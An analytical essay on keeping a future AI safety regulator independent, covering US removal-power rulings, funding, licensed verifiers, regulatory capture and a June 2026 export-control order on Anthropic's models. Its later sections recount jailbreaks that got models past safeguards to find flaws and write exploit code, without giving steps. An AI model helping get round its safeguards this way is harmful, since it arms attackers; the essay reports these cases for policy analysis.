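To reconcile this with *Slaughter*, Roberts placed the Fed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which Congress had largely kept out of presidents' control. The exception covers the powers the Fed already has. In a footnote, he warned that Congress might not be able to add regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

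The four dissenters had different objections:

- Justice Clarence Thomas thought that presidents could fire Fed governors at will. In his view, the early banks had no governmental power over anyone, and the Fed's founders had copied European central banks instead.
- Justice Samuel Alito, with Gorsuch, thought the Court had reached for difficult questions that the lower courts had barely considered.
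- Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito that the Court had decided too much, and asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it.

Barrett asked a good question, and Roberts gave it only a few paragraphs. The Fed's protection now depends on an analogy that four of the nine justices declined to endorse, although only Thomas rejected it outright.

The ruling didn't settle whether Cook had done what Pulte alleged, or whether that would be sufficient cause to remove her. It also left Trump free to try again with proper notice, and he soon did. According to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026), the White House sent Cook a letter dated 5 August 2026 saying that Trump was considering removing her and giving her until 26 August to respond. The letter closely follows Roberts's test, claiming a "distinct nexus" between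 care in financial matters and a governor's duties. Cook's lawyers called the allegations baseless and promised to fight. At that point she faced no criminal charge, and her lawsuit had gone back to the lower courts, as Daily Sabah's *Trump mounts new bid to oust Fed Governor Lisa Cook* reports.

For-cause protection had kept Cook in office for a year, but she had spent that year defending herself. Officials with less money or patience might have resigned, and others may decide that an unpopular vote isn't worth the risk.

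### Protecting part of an agency

The Fed also regulates banks, which looks much more like the executive power in *Slaughter* than setting interest rates does. Executive Order 14215 exempts monetary policy but applies to the Fed's supervision and regulation of financial institutions.

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Fed governor, argued in October 2025 that this split between monetary policy and bank supervision is unworkable. When a bank borrows from the Fed to cover a short-term need, the loan creates new money, which is a matter of monetary policy. But to decide whether the bank may borrow, the Fed judges its financial health, which is a supervisor's job. Rules on how much capital banks must hold also serve both purposes, because lower interest rates do little for the economy if banks have lost too much money to lend.

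The grounds for a dismissal would be even harder to separate. If a president fired a governor and cited bank regulation, a court would have to decide whether the real reason was interest rates, and Tarullo doubted that judges could do this reliably. He concluded that the law should protect governors in all their work. *Cook* largely reached that result by upholding the Fed's structure together with its existing enforcement powers.

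An AI agency would have the same problem if only its testers, and not its licensing officials, were protected from removal. A president could fire a board member over an inconvenient test result and give a disagreement about licences as the reason. If the law allows protection only for testing, the testers should probably work in a separate organisation with its own leaders.

### What the rulings mean for an AI regulator

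If an American regulator made rules for AI developers, licensed their models and fined them, the president could very probably fire its leaders at will. Sunstein's proposed commission falls well within Roberts's test. Modelling the agency on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wouldn't help, since Sotomayor named that commission among those likely to lose their independence. AI regulation also has no counterpart to the First Bank of the United States, and Roberts's footnote makes it risky to give the work to the Fed.

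Congress could include for-cause protection anyway and hope that a future Court would uphold it. But when the justices strike down a removal clause, they usually leave the rest of the law in place, so the regulator would keep its powers and the president would control them. Gorsuch's warning therefore matters to anyone drafting an AI bill. A president could use model licensing to punish a developer that had criticised the administration, or to help its rival, and developers would lose confidence that a model meeting the standard would pass.

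Congress could provide that the agency's powers lapse if a court strikes down its leaders' protection from removal. This would prevent a president from taking over a regulator that Congress had meant to be independent, but it would also give a president who didn't want any AI regulation an easy way to get rid of it.

A body that only tested AI models and published the results might not have to answer to the president. Roberts accepted that an agency with no executive power need not do so, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. He contrasted the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from a 1976 case. Congress already has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and whose head the president can't dismiss. Congress could try to set up a similar office to test AI models.

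Whether the courts would allow this is unsettled, and may depend on how much the office could compel. If it relied on developers to volunteer their models, it could argue strongly that it used no executive power, but a developer with something to hide could refuse. If it could fine developers for refusing, it would be enforcing the law against private parties. A law that automatically banned any model that failed the office's tests would be a harder case, because the office would only publish results, but those results would determine whether a company could sell its product.

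### A president's promise, or protected findings

Sunstein's fallback, an unenforceable presidential promise, has more merit than one might expect. Gorsuch pointed out that the law gives members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, no explicit protection from removal, yet the commission had generally operated as an independent agency. The exemption from White House review of rules also rested only on a presidential order, and presidents of both parties respected it for over thirty years.

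But Trump ended that exemption with a signature, and *Slaughter* removed the assumption that protected the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both customs had been established for decades. A new AI commission would have only one president's promise, which wouldn't bind the next president and might not last as long as a commissioner's term.

Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, proposes protecting the technical findings rather than the independence of decision-makers. He argues that commissioners always had reasons to please presidents, so they were less independent than they appeared. Under his plan, the federal AI center would set measurement standards, and accredited private organisations would test models against thresholds set by Congress or regulators. Elected politicians would decide how to respond to the results. Congress, the states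 and the public could all act on the same findings, so an administration that ignored an awkward result could not stop others from using it. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that develops and promotes AI governance policies, so he has an interest in this model's success.

The plan fits current law and would make it more embarrassing for a president to approve a model that had publicly failed a test. But embarrassment may not be enough to prevent approval. In the licensing example, the government gained 2 by waiving the rule. It would keep that gain even if the test result were published, so it would still approve the model unless the public reaction reduced its payoff by more than 2.

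The findings would also be less protected than Freedman suggests. He says that a private tester that loses its independence will lose its accreditation. But if the federal center makes that judgement, an administration could use its control over the center to withdraw accreditation from a tester for reporting honestly. Freedman admits that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, though he thinks people know how to deal with such risks. State accreditation might be safer from federal interference, and he notes that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills on independent verification.

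### What European and British law permit

Neither the EU nor the UK has a constitutional rule like the one in *Slaughter*. EU law already requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority that takes no instructions, and governments may dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. Hungary tried to get around an earlier version of these rules by replacing its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, which ended the commissioner's term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this illegal in 2014. The EU could require similar protection for national AI regulators. It would have less freedom with a new agency of its own, because the court has limited how much discretion the EU can give bodies the treaties don't mention.

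In the UK, Parliament could pass an ordinary law giving the head of the AI Security Institute a long term and protection from removal without cause, and no court could strike that law down. A later government with a majority could repeal the law just as easily, but it would have to do so in public.

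## Money, expertise and access to models

Even a regulator whose leaders nobody can dismiss needs money, technical experts and access to models. A legislature can underfund it, developers can hire away its best staff, and a developer that controls access to its model can limit how much the regulator learns. All of this can happen with little notice because nobody has to fire an official or give an order.

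### Who pays, and who can stop paying

| Source of money | Who can cut it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Congress every year, often at the president's suggestion | Staying on good terms with the politicians who write the budget |
| Fees that firms must pay by law | Congress, by changing the law; a large payer, if it can move to another regulator | Keeping the largest payers |
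| Self-funding, as at the Fed | Congress, by changing the law | Following the mandate, with little outside pressure to control costs |
| Voluntary industry money | Any contributor, at any time | Findings that contributors can live with |

The American center for AI testing depends on appropriations, and $10 million a year pays for little testing. A bill that Representative Obernolte co-wrote in the summer would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That would pay for far more, but the funding would end in 2029, the year the next president takes office.

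An administration can also expand an agency's duties while asking Congress to cut its budget. The White House budget for 2027 proposed cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In June, the president's order on frontier models gave the same agency a part in designing classified tests of those models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

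A regulator funded by fees can still depend on politicians. Nuclear companies pay nearly all the costs of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend. If a regulator can keep and spend its fees without Congress's approval, it may instead become dependent on the firms that pay them.

That happened to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks and was funded by their fees. A bank could switch to another regulator by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank, supplied at least 12% of the office's revenue. The bank's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would supply 20%. They would have less power than Washington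 Mutual if they could not choose another regulator, but they could still threaten to move work abroad.

The Fed pays its own costs, mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, and in normal years sends the surplus to the Treasury. An AI regulator would have no such income, but Congress could fund it from another agency's income, as it did in 2010 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. The next year Congress cut the maximum draw by nearly half, and the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, declined to take the next instalment, saying the bureau had enough money. The secure funding was of little use once the president controlled the person who had to request it.

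### Plans for an AI version of FINRA

Several proposals in 2026 would have had the AI industry pay for its own oversight, as American brokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers must join and pay, so a firm can't withdraw its money because it dislikes a fine.

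*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) develops a plan that Thomas first proposed in April. Since the president can now dismiss the leaders of any agency that might supervise the new body, the plan relies on the body's own board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would have much influence over the budget. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy.

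Google published its version on 25 June. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, described a federally overseen, industry-backed organisation that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

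On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a framework for a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Independent technical experts would sit on its board, and industry would pay for staff and computing power. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year.

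Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. The report, which Claims Journal republished, relied on anonymous sources, who said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear how the regulator would be funded.

All these plans have a legal difficulty, because American courts don't let a private body make binding rules unless a government agency can approve or reject them. The more control the agency has, the safer the arrangement is in court, but since *Slaughter* that control belongs to the president. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would approve the rules and the budget, and it could veto new board members. Thomas would limit the agency's power to rewrite rules, require it to give reasons and let courts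 review disputes. A president would find this body harder to control than an ordinary agency, but an unfriendly supervisor could still delay its rules.

### From a regulator to a voluntary accord

By early December 2026, none of these plans had produced a regulator. The White House had been divided over AI oversight since at least May, when the adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order on government review of models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that the decision surprised and annoyed Bessent and the chief of staff. A later draft order would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

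The proposed body also became less independent as the plan developed. By mid-September, the Treasury wanted a body that reported to a Treasury official, according to the law professor Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI said it was exploring a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

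The voluntary accord of 29 September took the place of a regulator, at least for now. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that each company promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

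The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Their deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier, so an auditor could start work before the company had settled the standards for the controls being audited.

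### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers. Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The latest full text is the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The revision would let states keep stricter laws and, according to Lau and colleagues, would require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

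That text covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, or verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would also assess models that the developer used only internally.

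The process would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
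4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a verifier's findings. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

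Supporters think private verifiers would have more expertise than a government department could build quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill draws on specialists and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, Freedman's nonprofit, argues that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed.

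The government's part in the scheme would be less secure. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire, would appoint the Under Secretary. The bill would charge developers fees to cover their registration, but it has no similar fee for supervising verifiers. Without money from Congress for that supervision, the Under Secretary would struggle to tell good verifiers from lenient ones.

### When firms choose their own assessors

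Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The bill requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. It is stricter about a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, where it bans payments that depend on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

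Credit-rating agencies are the nearest precedent. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s they have earned most of their fees from the bonds' issuers. Before 2008, a bank that had packaged home loans into a security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. Many investors needed top grades to satisfy regulators or their own rules, so a top grade was valuable even if it was wrong. In 2011, the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

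Bad incentives probably don't explain all of this. The agencies had little experience of nationwide falls in house prices, so even an honest agency could have been too optimistic. But an agency that became more cautious risked losing business to its rivals, which gave it a reason not to look too closely at its assumptions. AI verifiers would have even less experience of the disasters they were supposed to prevent. They would also have very few possible clients, so losing one would significantly reduce their income.

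The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because the assessors worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and made it more powerful during development without key FAA officials realising. Faulty readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

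In 2020, a House committee that had investigated the crashes reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure.

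FRONTIER Act verifiers would work for separate companies, so a developer couldn't threaten an assessor's promotion. The FAA's lack of expertise is more relevant to AI. The agency had handed over so much of the work that its engineers didn't know enough about the software to ask the right questions. A small office in the Commerce Department could become similarly dependent on the verifiers it licensed.

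### What would make an assessor report bad news

Whether a verifier has a financial incentive to report a weakness depends on the sums and probabilities involved. Suppose, hypothetically, that a verifier expects to make $100 million in profit from a developer over the life of their contract, and finds a weakness with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If it reports the weakness, there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace the verifier, so reporting costs it $50 million on average. If it keeps quiet and the disaster happens, it will lose its licence and $500 million of future profit from all its clients. With a 1% chance of that, keeping quiet costs it only $5 million on average.

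The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. In the example, however, that incentive is worth only $5 million. The bill's section on verification doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a bad report, though the Under Secretary might be able to add a rule against it.

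Random assignment would remove the $50 million cost, because the developer couldn't choose a replacement. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, provide good evidence for this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a new system that assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

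In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study randomly assigning rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products. The SEC never introduced such a system. With AI, the main difficulty would be finding enough qualified verifiers to assign. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Developers would no longer choose their assessors, but the president would control the people who assessed the models.

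The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance to verification because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. If an insurer had to pay $10 billion after the disaster in the example, a 1% chance of that would cost it $100 million on average. The insurer would then do better to insist on a repair, even at the risk of losing the client.

An insurer can't lose more than it has, however. If it had $1 billion and the disaster cost $100 billion, the same 1% chance would cost it only $10 million on average, so it might take the risk to keep the client. Insurers would also have few past claims to base prices on. Still, they would have more at stake than verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act, which would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct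 by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, but with this much, verifiers would have little to lose except their licences.

A public majority on the board is meant to protect an industry-funded body as a whole from industry influence, not just a single assessment. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that public governors' interests can shift over time, so the majority may gradually stop representing the public. Thomas would require new independent governors to win support from a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This would produce governors whom developers respect, but also let developers block candidates likely to be strict.

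The Council on Foreign Relations would also separate funding by purpose, letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but using only non-industry money to define what counts as safe. International accounting standards show that a partial separation is possible. Gadinis describes how professional accounting bodies set up a standards committee in 1973, and the SEC later refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, the committee's successor became a full-time board whose members gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a separate foundation. The SEC could insist on this because the standard-setters wanted its recognition. AI developers would have a similar reason to accept a separation if they needed a government's approval to sell their models.

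Capture can also make rules too strict for smaller companies. Established developers could support expensive tests that they can afford but new competitors can't. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned that such requests could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent told a House committee the large labs must not capture their regulator, because that would stop innovation. Public governors who watch only for leniency could miss this problem.

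### Staff who can understand the models

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the American center's whole budget would pay for ten engineers. Most federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000. Congress could allow higher pay, but Thomas doubts that it would let civil servants earn $1 million. This is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body.

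An official who could earn five times as much at a developer might avoid offending a future employer. The evidence is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave unusually favourable ratings to companies they were about to join. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI testers seem closer to the analysts, because they would assess the same few companies that might hire them. A law could make them wait before joining a developer, but a long wait would deter many of the people the regulator most needs.

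Borrowing staff from developers would give the regulator current knowledge without adding permanent salaries. Thomas would let the borrowed staff help draft technical rules while full-time employees did the testing and audits. The full-time employees would still need to know enough to notice when a borrowed expert had written a rule that favored one company.

Even excellent staff might not be able to assess the most advanced models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that developers' systems are doing more of the work themselves and revealing less of their reasoning. Better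 pay would help a regulator match the developers' experts, but those experts don't fully understand the models either. Methods for measuring safety are still weak.

What a regulator can credibly promise depends on how well its staff understand the models. It could promise to block any model that fails a particular test, or any model whose developer can't show that it is safe, but it couldn't honestly promise to find every danger in a model its staff don't understand well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that compulsory testing before release is effective only if the testing agency can keep pace with every new frontier model. An agency that falls behind will have to either delay models it can't assess or allow their release, and developers will push hard for release.

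### Access by consent or by right

Developers currently decide whether outsiders can test their models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that they usually grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. This access has produced some valuable work. Gadinis reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a way past its safeguards that worked on any subject, and published the result. He adds that METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in the spring with unreleased models from four labs.

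These cases show that developers will sometimes accept unwelcome findings. But an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one, and outsiders can't tell whether it has held something back. A developer also has the least reason to volunteer the model it is most worried about. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access, which would solve much of this problem if developers couldn't withdraw it.

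The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to access developers' systems, staff and unredacted records, and the Under Secretary could demand the verifiers' unredacted reports. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The smallest developer under this rule would have average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would hurt it, but it might have little effect on a developer with 20 times that revenue. A court could also order the developer to comply. State attorneys general could bring such a case, so enforcing the right wouldn't depend entirely on the president's Justice Department.

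Developers could still impose "reasonable" security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limits in its report. Some limits would be justified, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations warns. But a developer could also cite security to hide a problem, for example by letting testers see a model only on its own premises and for a few hours. The Under Secretary would need people with enough technical knowledge to judge whether security required such limits.

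## A clear mandate and decisions that outsiders can check

Britain's statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, and anyone can compare it with the Bank of England's target of 2%. If inflation is more than a percentage point off, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. The Bank may have a good excuse, such as a jump in oil prices, but it can't hide the miss, and it doesn't produce the figure itself.

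An AI safety regulator has no such figure. Its main job is to prevent rare events, so a year without an accident may reflect good work, luck or needless strictness. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 2% under good oversight and 4% under bad oversight. The chance of ten years without one is then about 82% under good oversight (0.98¹⁰) and 66% under bad oversight (0.96¹⁰). After ten such years, someone who initially thought good and bad oversight equally likely would put the chance of good oversight at only 55%. To be 90% sure, that person would need about 107 years without an accident.

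An accident in the first year would raise the probability that oversight was bad from 50% to 67%, but would not prove it. A good safety record wouldn't prove that oversight was good, since a regulator could get the best record by blocking every model.

Even if the chance of an accident were 4% a year, the average wait for one would be 25 years, so a regulator that quietly waived its own rules could expect to go undetected for a long time. This weakens the main penalty for breaking a promise, which is that people stop believing later promises.

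### When success means that nothing happens

Central banks have a similar problem with their other main task, keeping the financial system stable. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Central bank independence* (2026), a speech at Columbia University on 14 April, that independence is less robust for this task than for monetary policy. He thinks the usual reason for delegating still applies, since governments want a safe financial system but are tempted to relax standards to get more lending and growth. But no single number measures financial stability. Success comes "when nothing happens", meaning there is no crisis, and nobody can say exactly how much risk is acceptable.

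Financial regulators also work through many separate rules, most of which cost particular firms money. Bailey thinks the rules are essential only as a set, so a firm may be right when it argues that the system would survive without the one it dislikes. In his experience, the pressure on a regulator is strongest when it tells an individual firm to do something the firm doesn't want to do, and it grows as the last crisis recedes. When he once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people forget crises, a listener suggested that it was time to stop quoting Minsky.

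An AI regulator would face much the same pressure. It would deal with a few very large firms one at a time, and it could not point to an AI disaster on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis to remind people why its rules exist.

Bailey tentatively suggests giving central banks one overall objective, protecting the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability protects the assurance that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. This makes the purpose clearer, but I doubt it makes their work much easier to check, because a deposit keeps its full value until the bank gets into trouble.

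He adds that a central bank with a loose objective has a greater duty to explain what it is doing and why. An AI regulator's objective is even looser, so it would depend heavily on its explanations.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the American government forced two AI models off the market, and outsiders still can't tell whether the decision was right.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about Fable's release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

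Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to the Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it didn't describe.

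At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, the president's order on frontier models had ruled out compulsory licensing.

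Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that he gave no specific details of the security concern. But iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* says Reuters saw the letter and reported that he did give a reason, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could name a risk without giving evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. He also applied a rule about users from particular countries to foreigners from everywhere.

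The administration argued that Anthropic had released a dangerous model and then refused to fix a known vulnerability in it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, Rozenshtein reports. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had proof, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the warning, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give publicly, since Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports worries that China had gained access to Mythos.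 If officials believed that the public could now use a cyber weapon, it was reasonable to act the same day on incomplete evidence.

Critics thought the evidence was weak as well as incomplete. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, more than 80 security specialists asked Lutnick to lift the order. They argued that a model has to be able to recognise insecure code to write secure code, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Alex Stamos, one of the signatories, said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios'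 *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

Some also suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks the government needed a proper process whatever its motives, even if its evidence was sound.

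On 26 June, Lutnick let an approved list of American organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

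Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no appeal. The law firm had an interest in the matter because it had represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so the case didn't settle whether the order was lawful.

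The public evidence favors the critics in the argument about the jailbreak, but much of it comes from Anthropic. The public had to learn from Anthropic, which sells Fable, that the government's own AI center considered the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The remedy doesn't settle the matter either, because the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret. A filter on Fable would do little about Chinese access to Mythos, but the commitments may have dealt with that.

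The order made the government's threats more believable, but other developers couldn't tell how to avoid the same treatment. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but developers had to guess how officials would measure that level. Anthropic had tested with the government for weeks before the launch, but this had not protected it. Under those conditions, a developer's safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House. OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

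### Substitutes for a single number

Before anyone applies, a regulator could publish the result that would make it block a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that could serve as a starting point. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If a cut-off had been published, outsiders could have argued about whether Amazon's discovery reached it. But developers shouldn't choose the cut-off, since they would gain from a high one.

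The president's June order instead calls for classified benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. Publishing the tests in detail could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have moved the threshold to help or hurt a particular company. The regulator could give an auditor a sealed copy of the benchmarks in advance, so that the auditor could at least detect later changes.

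Written reasons let people compare one decision with the next. If a regulator blocks one model over a jailbreak and passes another with the same weakness, it has to explain the difference. Lutnick's letter was too general for such a comparison. A regulator can leave technical details out of its public reasons and still state which rule it applied, how serious it considered the risk and what the developer must do to end the order. If the regulator keeps those secret too, the developer can't tell whether it has complied, and nobody else can learn from the decision.

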